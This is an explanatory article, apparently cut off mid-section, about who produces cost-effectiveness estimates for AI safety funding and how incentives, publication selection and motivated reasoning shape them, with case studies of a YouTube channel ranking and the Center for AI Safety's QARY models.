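# Who produces AI safety impact estimates, and how incentives and selection shape them

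## What is an AI safety impact estimate, and who makes one?

AI safety is the research, training and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Donations and grants fund much of this work, so funders have to choose between, say, a training course for new researchers and a policy institute. An impact estimate can help them choose by putting a number on how much a project changes an outcome, often per dollar spent.

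The practice grew out of charity evaluation, which the reference entry *Charity evaluation* (2022) describes as investigating charities to decide whether they should receive funding, often by combining cost-effectiveness arithmetic with judgement about the team and its plans. The best-known evaluator is GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. Donors know it for publishing the spreadsheets behind its recommendations, so readers can change an assumption and see how the results change. In *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell reports $418 million in grants for 2025 and expects to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026. It mainly evaluates global health work, where researchers can run trials and count deaths. People who estimate the value of AI safety work use the same arithmetic without that kind of evidence.

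### The calculation

In its general form:

cost-effectiveness = (outcome with the project − outcome without it) ÷ cost

Suppose a training course costs $400,000, and a year later 20 of its graduates work in AI safety. That is $20,000 per researcher. But if 12 of the 20 would have entered the field anyway, the course added only eight, at $50,000 each. Those eight are its counterfactual impact, meaning the difference between what happened with the project and what would have happened without it. Anyone can check that 20 graduates work in the field, but the 12 is a guess about what they would have done without the course, and that guess raises the cost per researcher by a factor of two and a half.

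Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, adds that a placement enlarges the field only if the person would not otherwise have entered it and the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good. If employers would have found equally good people for four of the eight posts, the course added four researchers at $100,000 each, even though its graduates' careers are the same in either case.

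Measuring the effect of AI safety work is harder than counting researchers, because the work aims to lower the probability of a catastrophe that may never happen. Reaching 2040 without a catastrophe would not show that a particular grant had helped, since the same might have happened without it. Estimators therefore either stop at an earlier result they can count, such as the number of researchers, or guess how much the work lowered the probability of catastrophe.

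The things an estimate can count are proxies for impact. A training programme can count the researchers it produces. A more elaborate unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), a year of research weighted by the researcher's type and ability and by the topic's judged relevance to safety. Videos can be measured in quality-adjusted viewer minutes (QAVMs), which are minutes watched, weighted by the judged quality of the audience, the fidelity of the message and its fit with the evaluator's values. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, from August 2026, instead uses uptake, meaning whether a named outside actor will, by the end of 2028, take a costly, publicly documented action that relies on the project's work.

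Estimators also chain proxies together. In an outside assessment of the training programme AI Safety Camp, Sam Holton started from a cost of $30,000 per new researcher, assumed that each would go on to do ten quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), and arrived at 333 QARYs per $1 million. Holton thought this was similar to what the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had estimated for its own course. The similarity depends heavily on the assumed ten years. Assuming five gives 167, and Holton notes that the estimate depends a good deal on how soon one expects powerful AI to arrive.

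The alternative is to guess the change in the probability of catastrophe directly. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses the microdoom as its unit, meaning a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. The invented course adds eight researchers who work ten years each, or 80 research years. Someone who thinks 100 research years avert one microdoom will estimate that the course averts 0.8 microdooms, at $500,000 per microdoom. Someone who thinks it takes 10,000 research years will get $50 million per microdoom, and neither can point to an observation that would prove the other wrong.

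### Who produces the numbers, and what they gain

An interested estimator is a person or organization that stands to gain or lose money, standing or support depending on the estimate. Almost everyone who produces AI safety impact estimates is one to some degree. This is a reason to check their figures, but it doesn't prove the figures wrong, and not all of these interests favor higher estimates.

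The organisation that did the work often produces the estimate. A high figure helps it raise money and recruit. ARENA, a London course that teaches machine-learning skills for safety work, judged its January and February 2026 session "extremely successful" against its own four success criteria. It reported that the 29 in-person participants rated their enjoyment at 9.7 out of 10 on average. An organisation can also have reasons to estimate low, because a cautious figure is easier to defend to a sceptical funder and easier to beat the next year.

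Some organisations instead pay an outsider for the estimate, which makes it a commissioned evaluation. The evaluator's fee may not depend on the answer, but their chance of being hired again might. The client can also often decide what the evaluator looks at and whether anyone else sees the result. Evaluators do have a reputation to protect, which discourages flattery, since praise from a firm that flatters every client is worth little. Of the 17 AI safety talent programmes that Thomas-Walters audited, only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. An outsider can also have a stake in the method. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, which covers 18 funding proposals, discloses that its author works for the firm that sells the forecasting tool. The author therefore gains if the forecasts look useful, whatever they predict.

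A funder's incentives change once it makes a grant. Beforehand, it has good reason to want an accurate estimate, because it is about to spend money based on it. Afterwards, a high estimate vindicates the staff who chose the grant and helps attract other donors' money, while a low one can be used to justify ending support. Some funders have tried to remove the most obvious financial conflict, ties to AI companies, though they still have an interest in having chosen well. The online grant platform Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, by default donates the equity from its investments in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. Astralis, a European pooled fund, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

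Advocates of the cause also make estimates, and some state their existing views openly. *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024) names AI as the most important source of existential risk, expresses the most optimism about advocacy for regulation to pause or slow AI development, and then evaluates AI policy organisations one by one. For an estimator with these views, a high number for the cause supports an existing belief, as does a low number for a competing strategy within the cause, such as technical research that the advocate expects to finish too late.

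The remaining kind of evaluator has no connection to the project. An evaluation is independent if the evaluated organisation neither chose nor paid its author and the author has no stake in the result. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety and with no ties to the 17 programmes in the audit, comes close to meeting this standard. But a finding that a field evaluates too little creates work for evaluators, and the audit ends with an offer to help design a study. Its counts come mostly from the programmes' own web pages, so a sceptical reader can redo them.

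People outside a project have the clearest incentives to produce a low estimate of its impact. Many grant rounds divide a limited pot, so a poor score for one applicant can free money for another. The Corrigibility Research Fund, a small programme for research on AI systems that accept correction, awarded $132,000 in its first round to eight of more than 100 applicants. A critic wins attention by showing that an admired programme did little. Low estimates for AI safety as a whole help people who would rather see the money go to global health. A rival's estimate needs as much checking as the project's own.

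### Three routes to a skewed record

Incentives can most obviously shape an estimate through its inputs. Motivated parameter choice means choosing, knowingly or not, the defensible input values that favour a wanted result. In the invented course, suppose the number of graduates who would have entered the field anyway could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 16. An estimator could choose 8 without lying, and each added researcher would then cost about $33,000, compared with $100,000 at 16.

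Published estimates can also mislead when every evaluator is careful and honest. If five courses each add eight researchers, five evaluators with little data might estimate 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14. These estimates average eight, which is correct. But if only the organisations with a result of eight or more publish, readers see 8, 11 and 14 and conclude that such courses add 11 researchers on average, nearly 40 per cent too many. This is publication selection, the tendency for some results to become public more often than others because of what they show. A critic who publicised only the 2 and the 5 would create the opposite error, also without altering a figure. Organisations may have reasons other than embarrassment for keeping an analysis private, but if they keep poor results private more often, the distortion is the same.

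Selection by belief acts at an earlier stage, because the people who choose to estimate a cause's value tend to be those who already think it important. Suppose 100 competent people could do the work. Fifty put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent and fifty at 20 per cent, for an average of 10.5 per cent. People who think a danger is small seldom spend months calculating the value of reducing it, so suppose that only one of the sceptics takes up the work, along with ten of the worried. The average among those eleven is a little over 18 per cent, and any estimate proportional to that probability is about 1.7 times as high as it would be using the average of all 100. The higher estimate isn't necessarily wrong, since the worried may be right, and may have taken up the work because they had looked at the evidence longer.

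Readers can find biased inputs in a published spreadsheet, but they can't see the analyses that went unpublished or the estimates that sceptics would have made if they had thought the subject worth their time.

### Funders and evaluators in 2026

AI safety has few separate judges, so each one's leanings matter more than they would in a field with many. These are the seven largest funders in Manifund's digest of 1 November 2026, ranked by expected giving to AI safety this year. Many of the figures are best guesses from public information.

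| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss grantmaking nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
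| Astralis Foundation | Fund pooling money from over a dozen donors | not given | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds paid for by Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several funders, announced in July 2026 | $0 | $45M |

Adding six smaller funders brings the expected total for 2026 to about $1.85 billion, including some double counting. Coefficient's share is falling from roughly seven-tenths of the amounts listed for 2025 to a little over half, even though its spending more than doubles. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its technical safety, security and fieldbuilding work grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion this year, with $352 million committed in August alone.

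The rows overlap, and a small number of people's judgements direct a large part of the field's money. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and is also among the funders of Lightcone Commons. Some grantees depend on a single funder. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, names Coefficient Giving as its sole funder to start in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Inside Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

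More money may come from people who have mostly never been grantmakers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half its staff take part in a share-donation programme, and cites an estimate of $23 billion in pledged stock before the company's matching contribution. The seven co-founders have also pledged 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the pledges are not legally binding. Pollard (2026) writes in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, and that charities from global health to animal welfare hope for some of the money. It is unknown how much will reach AI safety, but 5 per cent of the employees' pledged stock would be $1.15 billion, about what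 Coefficient expects to commit this year. Donors without research staff will have to rely on other people's estimates, and these donors' wealth rises and falls with the value of an AI company.

AI safety has no equivalent of GiveWell. Nobody yet scores organisations across the field on a common scale, makes the inputs public and keeps the scores up to date. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for public cost-effectiveness analyses of AI safety charities, and Michael Dickens replied that "there is no AI safety GiveWell". That is still true more than a year later. Manifund considered taking on the role, and *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* describes the lessons from about 20 hours of work on the idea. By April 2026 Manifund had published one analysis, of AI safety YouTubers, and its founder Austin Chen said that no others were in the pipeline. That same month, in *We're building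 grantmaking.ai*, Brooks (2026) announced a public database meant as "Crunchbase meets GiveWell for AI safety". By November it had completed one $1 million grant round and had not announced a second. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, has explained the five AI grants it made in the first half of 2026, but those are a grantmaker's reasons for its own choices.

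## How can a stake in the answer change the numbers?

An estimator who wants a high number can choose several inputs in good faith that each lean slightly high. The estimate multiplies its inputs together, so these leanings compound, and the estimator rarely needs to falsify anything.

### Where the choices lie

An estimator first picks a unit. Counting researchers favours a course that turns out many junior ones, while counting QARYs favours a course that turns out a few senior ones. The estimator then decides whether to count only the cash spent or to include volunteers' hours and a borrowed office. The counterfactual share is usually a guess, as are the quality weights used to add unlike things together. The choice of comparison project also has a good deal of influence over the verdict, because $50,000 per added researcher looks cheap beside a programme that spends $100,000 and expensive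 beside one that spends $20,000.

The invented course, with its $400,000 budget and 20 graduates in the field, shows how much a stake in the answer can change an estimate. In the table, every input's favourable value is one and a half times as generous as its cautious one, and each comes with an argument a sensible person might accept.

| Input | Cautious | Favourable | Argument for the favourable value |
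|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates working in AI safety | 20 | 30 | Part-time and closely related jobs count too |
| Share who would not have entered otherwise | 40% | 60% | Several graduates credit the course |
| Share whose employers had no equally good candidate | 50% | 75% | Employers complain of a shortage |
| Years each graduate stays | 6 | 9 | Few early graduates have left |
| Quality weight | 1 | 1.5 | Graduates chose neglected topics |
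| Cost | $600,000 | $400,000 | Volunteers gave their time freely |

The cautious column gives 24 QARYs for $600,000, or 40 per $1 million. The favourable column gives about 182 for $400,000, or 456 per $1 million. The second rate is more than eleven times the first because six differences of a factor of 1.5 multiply to about 11.4. An auditor who checked the table row by row might approve every favourable value. A critic has the same freedom. If a supporter moves six inputs from a middle estimate by a factor of 1.5 in the favourable direction, and a critic moves all six the other way, their results differ by a factor of about 130.

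The leanings matter this much because they all point the same way. If each input were wrong by a factor of 1.5 but a coin toss decided the direction, the errors would largely cancel. The result would land within a factor of 2.25 of the right answer about four times in five, and would come out eleven times too high only once in 64. So a reader with the spreadsheet may learn more from counting how many inputs lean one way than from arguing about any single one. A wide spread between estimates doesn't by itself show a motive, though, since researchers with nothing obvious to gain have drawn conflicting conclusions from the same data on immigration.

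### How people lean without noticing

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and tend to use the methods that seem most appropriate, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer and tend to use the methods most likely to produce it. In Kunda's account, people with a directional goal are still trying to be rational. They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find one. Their search is biased because they recall mainly the facts and rules that support that conclusion, without noticing that they would have recalled others if they had wanted a different answer. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this.

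If the need for a justification limits bias, then bias can distort an estimate most where there is the least evidence. The director of the invented course can't come to believe that it produced 500 researchers. But the director may well find it easier to remember the three graduates who said the course changed their plans than the three who had already applied for safety jobs. This kind of bias can distort the counterfactual share more than it can distort the budget.

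Critics of this research long had a good objection, which Kunda takes seriously. People who reach flattering conclusions may simply find them more plausible, given what they already believed. The same could be true of an organisation that rates its own work highly, since its staff presumably joined because they thought the work valuable. The experiments that Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* avoid this problem by assigning the stake at random.

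The researchers paired students and gave both members of each pair the same file on a lawsuit over a road accident, in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. They randomly assigned one student to play the plaintiff and the other to play the defendant. Before bargaining, each student privately wrote down what settlement would be fair and guessed what a judge had awarded. Plaintiffs guessed higher than defendants, although both had read the same file and would earn a bonus for a close guess. The further apart the two guesses were, the more likely the pair was to fail to settle, which cost both students money.

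Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues then varied when the students learned their roles. When students learned their role before reading the file, the two sides' guesses were more than $18,000 apart on average, and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When they read the file first, the gap was about $7,000 and 6 per cent of pairs failed to settle. Both groups had the same stake by the time the bargaining began, so the difference must have come largely from how they read the evidence. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results.

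People arguing on someone else's behalf show the same tendency. Stark and Milyavsky, who ran a similar exercise with 468 law students, note that earlier research had found self-serving judgements of fairness among lawyers and law students acting for a client. The tendency also affects which comparisons people choose. Loewenstein and Babcock asked school board presidents and teachers' union leaders across Pennsylvania for a fair list of comparable districts nearby, as Scientific American's *A fun DIY science goodie* recounts. The districts the unions listed paid teachers more, on average, than those the boards listed.

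Unlike a student bargaining for an afternoon, an evaluator spends weeks on a spreadsheet and then publishes it, and publication may well reduce bias. In studies that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others reasoned more carefully and showed less of several common biases, but only if they were told before they saw the information. An evaluator should therefore benefit more from promising at the outset to publish every input than from deciding to publish once the answer is in. Another remedy is to list the weaknesses of one's own case. Babcock and Loewenstein report that when students did this before negotiating, the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35 per cent to 4.

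### A ranking of AI safety YouTube channels

A public argument over YouTube channels shows how such choices play out in AI safety. Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, ranked AI safety channels and podcasts by what they deliver per dollar. This was the one analysis to come out of Manifund's attempt at a GiveWell for the field. Marcus Abramovitch, who did most of the work, is one of Manifund's regrantors, people who recommend grants on the platform, and "Austin" is its founder, Austin Chen. Their unit, the quality-adjusted viewer minute, comes from this formula:

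QAVM = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the quality of the audience. A person chosen at random from the world's population counts as 1, and Abramovitch expects values to centre on 1 to 10, though an audience of only the US president might score a billion. Qf is the fidelity of the message, measured against the average video by Robert Miles, the best-known AI safety YouTuber. An evaluator who considers five minutes of another video worth one minute of Miles's gives the other video a Qf of 0.2. Qm measures how well the message fits the evaluator's own values, on a scale from −1 to 1. Someone who mainly wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety might give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause in AI development.

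Abramovitch estimated viewing time using a script that collected views and video lengths from YouTube, and assumed that the average viewer watched 33 per cent of a video. Where creators sent their own data, he used that instead. He included the market value of unpaid time in the costs and subtracted any income from advertising and sponsors.

On this basis, Abramovitch and Austin found that good channels deliver 150 to 300 QAVMs per dollar. They compared this with paying people the average world income to watch videos, which would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and with YouTube advertisements, which would buy about 8. They point out that both comparisons leave out the cost of making a video. The weights also account for part of the gap. A channel whose three weights multiply to 3 needs 50 to 100 real minutes per dollar to score 150 to 300.

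### Corrections and judgements

Michaël Trazzi, who runs the YouTube channel The Inside View and its TikTok account, replied within a day that the TikTok account should score 389 QAVMs per dollar rather than the 18 in the ranking. He used his own viewing data and a lower cost. In separate comments, he also raised the combined quality weights from 0.1 to 1.0 for TikTok and from 0.2 to 2.7 for YouTube.

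Trazzi called the 18 and the 389 QAVMs, but the arithmetic fits unweighted viewer minutes per dollar. At Abramovitch's cost of $24,000, a score of 18 implies 432,000 minutes, and Trazzi said the count was too low by a factor of about ten. If the scores are unweighted, the changes combine as follows.

| Inputs | Viewer minutes | Cost | Weight | QAVMs per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from Abramovitch | 432,000 | $24,000 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
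| Trazzi's viewing data | 3.1 million | $24,000 | 0.1 | 13 |
| Trazzi's viewing data and cost | 3.1 million | $8,000 | 0.1 | 39 |
| All from Trazzi | 3.1 million | $8,000 | 1.0 | 389 |

The two ends of the table differ by a factor of 216. A factual correction accounts for a factor of about seven, and better data settles that kind of disagreement no matter who supplies it. TikTok doesn't give outsiders a total watch time, and Trazzi had to add it up clip by clip. When Abramovitch asked for data on the day he meant to publish, Trazzi sent view counts. Abramovitch multiplied them by an average length and an assumed share watched to estimate watch time.

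The cost is harder to classify. Trazzi counted only the four weeks that a grant had paid for, which came to $8,000 at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch counted every week since the first clip in mid-June, paid or not, and eventually settled on 13 weeks and $26,000. He argued that creators could otherwise raise their scores temporarily by not paying themselves, and said he had treated every channel this way. Counting unpaid weeks seems right for a donor deciding whether to fund the next six months, because the creator will want a salary. A donor asking what past donations bought might reasonably count only the $8,000. Under either rule, the minutes and the costs have to cover the same weeks. Trazzi eventually told Abramovitch he was free to use $26,000, and put the viewing over that whole period at 4.15 million minutes. That makes 160 minutes per dollar, about nine times the published 18 and less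 than half of 389.

This gave a usable number for one account but didn't settle the rule. Robert Miles raised the same problem a few days later. Abramovitch and Austin had put the cost of his videos at $1 million, valuing ten years of work at $100,000 a year, while Miles thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants. Chen replied that the larger figure was meant to include the income Miles had given up, and called the calculation tricky. Miles also reported 46 million minutes of watch time on his channel, compared with the script's estimate of 32 million, and wanted to add 97 million more from his appearances on Computerphile, a computer science channel. He concluded that the ranking understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. Only the change from 32 to 46 million minutes is a plain correction. Adding the Computerphile minutes raises the question of whether to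 count that channel's production costs too.

All the weights are judgements, though some rest on evidence. For the YouTube channel, Trazzi's 2.7 came from an audience quality of 6, a fidelity of 0.45 and a message score of 1. He supported the 6 with advertising income of $14.80 per thousand views, which he took to be near the top of the range for Britain and the United States. For TikTok, he raised the audience quality from 2 to 3, citing an audience that was 88 per cent over 25. Abramovitch held that reposted clips of other people's podcasts convey a message poorly. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, partly agreed with each of them. He thought 0.2 was unreasonable for the YouTube channel but 0.1 was possibly fair for TikTok.

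Trazzi gave his YouTube channel the maximum message score (Qm) because he reasoned that what he posts there is by definition what best fits his values. The formula allows every creator to do the same. Qm measures agreement with whoever fills in the spreadsheet, so a creator's and a donor's QAVM scores for the same channel measure different things, and no data could reconcile them.

Outside criticism did change one of the weights. Trazzi had first given his TikTok clips a fidelity of 0.9. Nanda doubted this because he thought most people on TikTok scroll idly and take in little. Trazzi replied with retention figures, including that 15.5 per cent of viewers had watched his most popular clip to the end. But he also compared his scale with Abramovitch's, on which a respected long-form podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, scored only 0.5. He cut the 0.9 to 0.45, which halved the account's overall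 weight from 2.0 to 1.0, and wrote that Nanda had been right. Nanda's scepticism had led him to recheck his number within hours of posting it, though nobody had given him new data.

### The same data in another unit

Michael Dickens made a larger change to the ranking without changing the data or the weights. He used the spreadsheet that Abramovitch and Austin had published, but divided views, instead of viewer minutes, by cost. Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217 views per dollar, six times as many as AI in Context, which came second with 36. Robert Miles had 7, and Doom Debates came last with 1. When Dickens combined views and minutes with a geometric mean, AI in Context came first, the TikTok account fifth, and Doom Debates last again.

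Dickens suspected that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first, in which case counting minutes would overrate long videos. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, even though the second adds up to more minutes. He objected that short videos ranked low because of the chosen metric, not because of anything learned about the videos. Abramovitch wasn't sure about Kaufman's case, but was fairly confident that he would prefer the hour-long video if 5 or 6 million people watched it. By that answer, a minute of the long video is worth at least 55 to 65 per cent of a minute of the short one. Discounting long videos by that much would not give an account with 18 minutes per dollar a high ranking, but it could change the order of channels with similar scores.

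This dispute rests on a disagreement about what videos are for. Abramovitch asked when anyone had last taken action because of a one-minute clip. Matt Brooks replied that hardly anyone acts because of a single video of any length, but that a short clip can steer a person's feed towards more videos on the subject. If action is the goal, an evaluator could try to count it. Trazzi, a fellow creator, pointed to Siliconversations, a channel that wasn't in the ranking. Its video urging viewers to write to their representatives led to some 2,000 emails from 80,000 views. By his account, a video with the same aim on a much bigger channel, Rational Animations, produced fewer. A ranking by emails per dollar, as he proposed, might have put a channel at the top that the original list left out.

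### Stakes on both sides

The evaluators had interests too, and they stated some of them. Austin and Abramovitch's version for Manifund's newsletter begins with a note from Chen that AI safety videos are among Manifund's most popular projects and that Manifund may push further in this direction. The note adds that it might run a fellowship for creators at Mox, a venue in San Francisco. In its pitch for the fellowship, Mox proposes to pay twenty new creators for three months and cites a return of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar from AI safety videos. A high figure for videos as a class therefore strengthens the case for a programme close to the evaluators. The figure is also a poor guide to how new creators would do, because the channels people can name are the ones that succeeded. Another commenter on the ranking observed that anyone judging the whole approach would have to include the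 efforts that collapsed or never found an audience.

The ranking's two evaluators had already made opposite decisions about funding Trazzi's account. A month before the ranking appeared, Trazzi had sought $40,000 for 20 weeks of work in a Manifund funding request, *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel to reach tens of millions*. Abramovitch declined to contribute. He wrote that the project did not meet his bar for cost-effectiveness and that cheaper workers could achieve four or five times as much for the money, although he was uncertain about its raw impact per dollar and planned a project to look into that. Chen, who had also funded Trazzi's earlier documentary, gave a small amount and remarked that he "might be biased". Abramovitch told Trazzi that he had planned the analysis before seeing the request and had not adjusted any weights to push the account down. Readers can't verify that, but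 they can change the weights and see how the results change.

Creators tended to favour methods that suited their own channels. Many wanted credit for future growth, including the host of Doom Debates, a young channel that scored badly. Abramovitch refused because every creator could make that case and he saw no fair way to judge between them. He thought it natural for creators to prefer an analysis that gave them better numbers.

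Yet the ranking would have been worse without input from people with a stake in it. Abramovitch had assumed that viewers of AI Species watched half of each video. Its creator, Drew Spartz, told him that 30 to 35 per cent was more realistic and sent the raw data, which cut the channel's score by about a third. Rational Animations disclosed that it had spent nearly $4.4 million, when public grant records had suggested about $3.5 million, and its score fell by a fifth. Without such input, Abramovitch and Austin would also have kept a viewing figure for TikTok that was several times too low.

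The person with the most to gain from an estimate is often the only one who has the data it needs. An evaluator can use that person's data without letting them set the weights. Abramovitch usually asked for screenshots of the viewing figures, which makes it riskier to send a false number. Screenshots don't help when a creator doesn't reply, and a creator whose private figures are worse than the public estimate has a reason not to.

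Rivals can supply some of the missing data. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had not answered Abramovitch's request for data on its podcast, so he compared the views of its entire YouTube channel, 17 million, with a cost of $500,000. Trazzi added up the views on the podcast's playlist and got about 1 million. He was competing with that podcast for a place in the ranking, but anyone can check his total because the playlist is public.

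## What do AI safety organisations report when they evaluate themselves?

Abramovitch took data from the YouTube creators but set the weights himself. An organisation that evaluates its own work supplies both the data and the weights, and outsiders can check only what it publishes. The fullest published example is a set of cost-effectiveness models commissioned by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and published in July 2023. The models come close to a self-evaluation because CAIS staff supplied many of the inputs and several of the programmes were CAIS's own, though CAIS didn't fully endorse every number.

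### The CAIS models

The models count benefits in QARYs. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023), one of the posts that present them, defines one QARY as 2,000 hours of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning field, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it. Other work converts into QARYs at fixed rates. A professor's hour counts as ten of a scientist's hours, and an engineer's or PhD student's hour counts as a tenth of one. An hour on a topic ten times as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness counts as ten hours on adversarial robustness.

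For each participant, the models add up these contributions over the 60 years after a programme starts:

QARYs = researcher type × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

They do this once with the programme and once without it, and the difference is the benefit.

In the simplest worked example, a programme costs $100,000 and reaches 100 researchers. It raises the relevance of their work to safety from 0 to 0.01 throughout their careers, on a scale where adversarial robustness is 1. Every other factor equals 1, so each participant produces 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs and the group produces 60. Dividing by $0.1 million gives 600 QARYs per $1 million. The result would be the same if 99 participants ignored the programme and one switched to adversarial robustness for 60 years.

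CAIS then replaced these invented values in its models with estimates for real programmes. Three were events at leading machine-learning conferences: a social, a workshop that gave prizes for papers, and a contest to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model. For comparison, CAIS estimated the value of paying a very able scientist or PhD student to study trojans.

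| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan detection prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Funding a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

Nobody could buy 29,000 QARYs at the social's rate, because a million dollars would pay for about 190 socials, and CAIS noted that socials scale much less well than workshops and prizes.

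### Where the social's score comes from

The budgets were the most certain inputs. Attendance was less certain, because CAIS made only a very rough estimate of how many people stayed at the social for more than five minutes. Almost all the other inputs were judgements. The default values came from surveys of practitioners and from CAIS staff, and *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* calls them "first-pass guesses", mostly second-hand and made after a short moment of thought.

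CAIS showed how the social's score changed as each group of inputs entered the model.

| Inputs so far | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and attendance, with the simple example's other values | 180 | 34,000 |
| Plus researcher type | 400 | 77,000 |
| Plus ability and topic relevance | 2,100 | 394,000 |
| Plus productivity, leaving AI and the time discount | 150 | 29,000 |

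The last step cuts the score by a factor of about 14, mainly because the model discounts research by 20 per cent for each year it lies in the future. At that rate, a year of research done eight years from now counts for about a sixth as much as one done today. CAIS reasoned that new research topics grow quickly, so people who arrive early have more influence, and it considered even a 30 per cent rate plausible. It acknowledged that others might prefer later research, because there will be more advanced models to study. The discount hardly affects the ranking of the three conference events, but it lowers the scores of student courses relative to all three, because students won't do most of their research for years.

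CAIS also used its own judgement to score each topic's relevance. It gave trojans 10 and power aversion (research on AI systems that avoid gaining power) 100. On these scores, a hypothetical power-aversion prize with a smaller award would produce 9,900 QARYs per $1 million, 25 times as many as the trojan prize. Like the message score in the YouTube ranking, the relevance score measures how closely a topic matches the views of whoever fills in the model. CAIS warned that a programme's estimated impact could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of relevance.

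For the social, though, the estimate depends most on how much the evening changed what attendees went on to study. CAIS assumed a very slight but lasting shift. A reader who worked through the published code found that the model assumed about 312 attendees and raised the average relevance of their research from about 0.21 to 0.26. The reader was surprised that a social could add half a QARY per person. The same shift would occur if one or two of the 312 left irrelevant work for a topic like trojans and stayed with it.

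Seen this way, the social's lead over direct funding looks robust. Its score is about 170 times the scientist's, so the two would be equal if the true shift were 170 times smaller than estimated. That smaller shift amounts to about a 1% chance that the social permanently moved one typical attendee to a topic like trojans, and a $5,200 event might well have that much effect.

But CAIS had not measured any shift. People who go to an AI safety social may already work on safety or plan to, and if the evening changed nobody's research, nearly all of the 150 QARYs disappear. Better figures for attendance or productivity wouldn't help, because the model multiplies them by the shift. The scientist's score has a similar weakness, because CAIS assumed that the scientist was ten times as able as the average researcher and would otherwise have worked on something irrelevant. A grant for work that someone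 would have done anyway also adds nothing, though a funder, unlike the organiser of a social, can see what a grantee works on. CAIS recommended that later assessments compare participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group.

Some results went against CAIS's interests. It scored its own summer course in machine-learning safety for undergraduates at 19 QARYs per $1 million, about half the score for funding a PhD student. This admission did CAIS little harm, since it had already dropped the course and expected the replacement to do better. But CAIS also tended to make optimistic assumptions when it was unsure about other organisations' programmes. The organisers of the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high-school students, were too busy to discuss the inputs, and the programme scored only 4.7 despite this optimism.

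CAIS also published its code and warned readers to treat the results as a starting point for discussion. It did not conclude from the social's higher score that it should drop the workshop or the prize. One commenter couldn't tell which of the critical inputs were based on CAIS's own views and which on evidence such as feedback surveys. For the social, at least, the published code let an outside reader find the most important number and ask for its source.

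### Career changes at 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours gives career advice. Its *Half-year update* for late 2025 announces a new edition of its career guide, with chapters explaining why AI is "the most pressing issue facing society". To evaluate itself, the organisation has to estimate the good that people do in careers they would not have had without it.

80,000 Hours once gave each change of plan a score, such as 1, 10 or 100. A typical 1 was someone who pledged to donate part of their income because of 80,000 Hours, and a 10 was a change the organisation would trade for ten of those. In 2019 it decided to replace this system with two others.

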